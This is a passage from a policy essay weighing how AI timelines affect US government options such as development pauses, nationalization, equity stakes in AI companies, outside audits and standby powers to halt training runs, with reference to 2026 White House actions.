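A pause helps most on a short timeline, which is also when politicians have the least time to agree on one. A one-year pause sacrifices the same amount of progress on any timeline, so a government that expects superhuman AI in 24 years would give up a year of useful products for almost no benefit.

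Real pauses would be less effective than the table suggests. If factories kept making chips, developers could train much larger models as soon as the pause ended. If that let them recover half of the lost time, a one-year pause would delay progress by only six months.

Foreign competitors might also keep working during a pause. If Chinese models trail American ones by about six months, the United States could lose its lead by pausing alone for roughly that long. Limits on chip sales to China could widen the lead and so allow a longer pause. Lau and colleagues report that leaders of both parties in the House want such limits in the annual defense bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. But a country that falls further behind has more reason to sabotage the leader or reject a joint pause.

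The effect of nationalization on the timeline therefore depends on what the government wants. The present administration would probably race. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump replied that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Two weeks later he promised to "never stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Nationalization could shorten the timeline by moving the laboratories from executives who want to slow down to a president who doesn't.

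### Where current US policy fits

In an interview, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading laboratories but said of taking shares in them, "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His government has instead combined voluntary commitments with more control over what it buys.

The purchasing side began in June 2026 with a national security memorandum. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum gave agencies 120 days to find faster ways to buy advanced models from several suppliers. It also asked the FBI and other agencies to form "deep, proactive" partnerships with AI companies. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must help guard frontier models and data centers against foreign adversaries. This is the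 mildest form of soft nationalization, and it makes sense on any timeline because theft is already a danger.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order from the same week, is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It sets up voluntary cooperation with the industry to find software weaknesses and distribute fixes, and it expands the hiring of cybersecurity specialists. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the two directives as a turn from leaving companies fairly free to a more "custodial" approach.

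The White House accord that six companies signed in September reaches further into their operations. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. CNA reports that the companies agreed on December 3 that their board committees would aim to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance.

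Those deadlines are early enough to matter even if a SAR arrives in mid-2027. But an auditor who found a serious danger in March could only report it, so on a short timeline the accord provides information but no way to act on it. On a longer timeline, Congress could add the power to stop a training run. Voluntary promises can gain some legal force before then. Arnold & Porter warn that regulators could pursue a company that misled the public or its investors about whether it was keeping its promises.

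Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. An executive order told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and for now the two terms have the same legal meaning, so the force's name is not evidence of how capable AI has become. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organizations, among others.

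*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told laboratories in October to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force's 120-day period ends in February 2027. It could become the kind of task force Bostrom recommends, but no law backs it, so its influence depends on the president's support.

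A separate task force at the Justice Department coordinates prosecutions. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its main concern is misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. The task force will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", so it is unlikely to lead to nationalization.

Equity stakes are the closest the administration has come to public ownership. Sam Altman has reportedly proposed that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a public fund (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). In November, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for a stake in Nvidia, although Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) found no sign of talks. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans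 of hypocrisy for accepting such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists.

A 5% stake would do almost nothing on a short timeline. It carries too few votes to stop a training run, and any dividends would come later. Over decades, it could give the public a useful share of the profits. The policy therefore suits a long timeline, even though officials in the administration behind it say they are preparing for superintelligence.

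The midterm elections may change the policy mix. Vesti.bg's *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите по предпазни мерки* reports an interview in which Trump said he had nothing against guardrails and would work with Democrats on them, as long as they didn't leave the United States a "distant second" to China. He didn't say which guardrails he would accept.

### Measures that hold up on every timeline

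The date is too uncertain for a government to plan for only one timeline. Some measures are worth taking under all three timelines, while others help under one and do harm under another.

| Measure | One to three years | Four to ten years | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits and incident reports | Reveal how little time is left | Supply the evidence for triggers | Can prevent a needless takeover |
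| Government help with security | Protects models that may soon automate research | Protects a growing lead | Still prevents ordinary theft |
| Better defenses for software and infrastructure | Partial protection at best | Useful | Most useful |
| Standby power to halt a company's work | The only drastic step that could be ready in time | Gives triggers their force | Rarely needed, but open to abuse |
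| Small nonvoting stake | Almost no effect | Some revenue | Larger revenue |
| Open release of the strongest models | Potentially irreversible harm | Depends on the model | Supports competition and defense |
| Full public ownership | Probably too late | Feasible, with large risks | Decades of running costs |

Outside audits are the safest choice because uncertainty about timelines is what makes them valuable. If METR's team had found no acceleration at Anthropic, that would have been a good reason to wait. The auditors would need the legal right to see unreleased models and to give officials a full report, even if the public version has to leave out trade secrets. The government would also need technical staff who can understand the full report. Hiring them takes time whether timelines are short or long, and they would be useful even if the government never nationalized anything.

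Standby powers are harder to design but could make the largest difference. Congress could pass a law now that lets a regulator stop a dangerous training run or release, or temporarily replace a company's leaders, as the 2008 law allowed for the mortgage companies. With a median timeline of one year, officials who had to wait ten months for such a law during a crisis would have a 56% chance of acting in time. If the law were already in place, they could act within days, and the chance would be about 99%.

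A president could misuse the same law to punish a company that refused a military contract. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring published evidence from independent auditors, a court hearing within days and a vote to extend any takeover beyond a few months. It could also make the law expire every three years unless renewed. If AI progress slowed, lawmakers could let the power lapse without the government ever having had to own a company.
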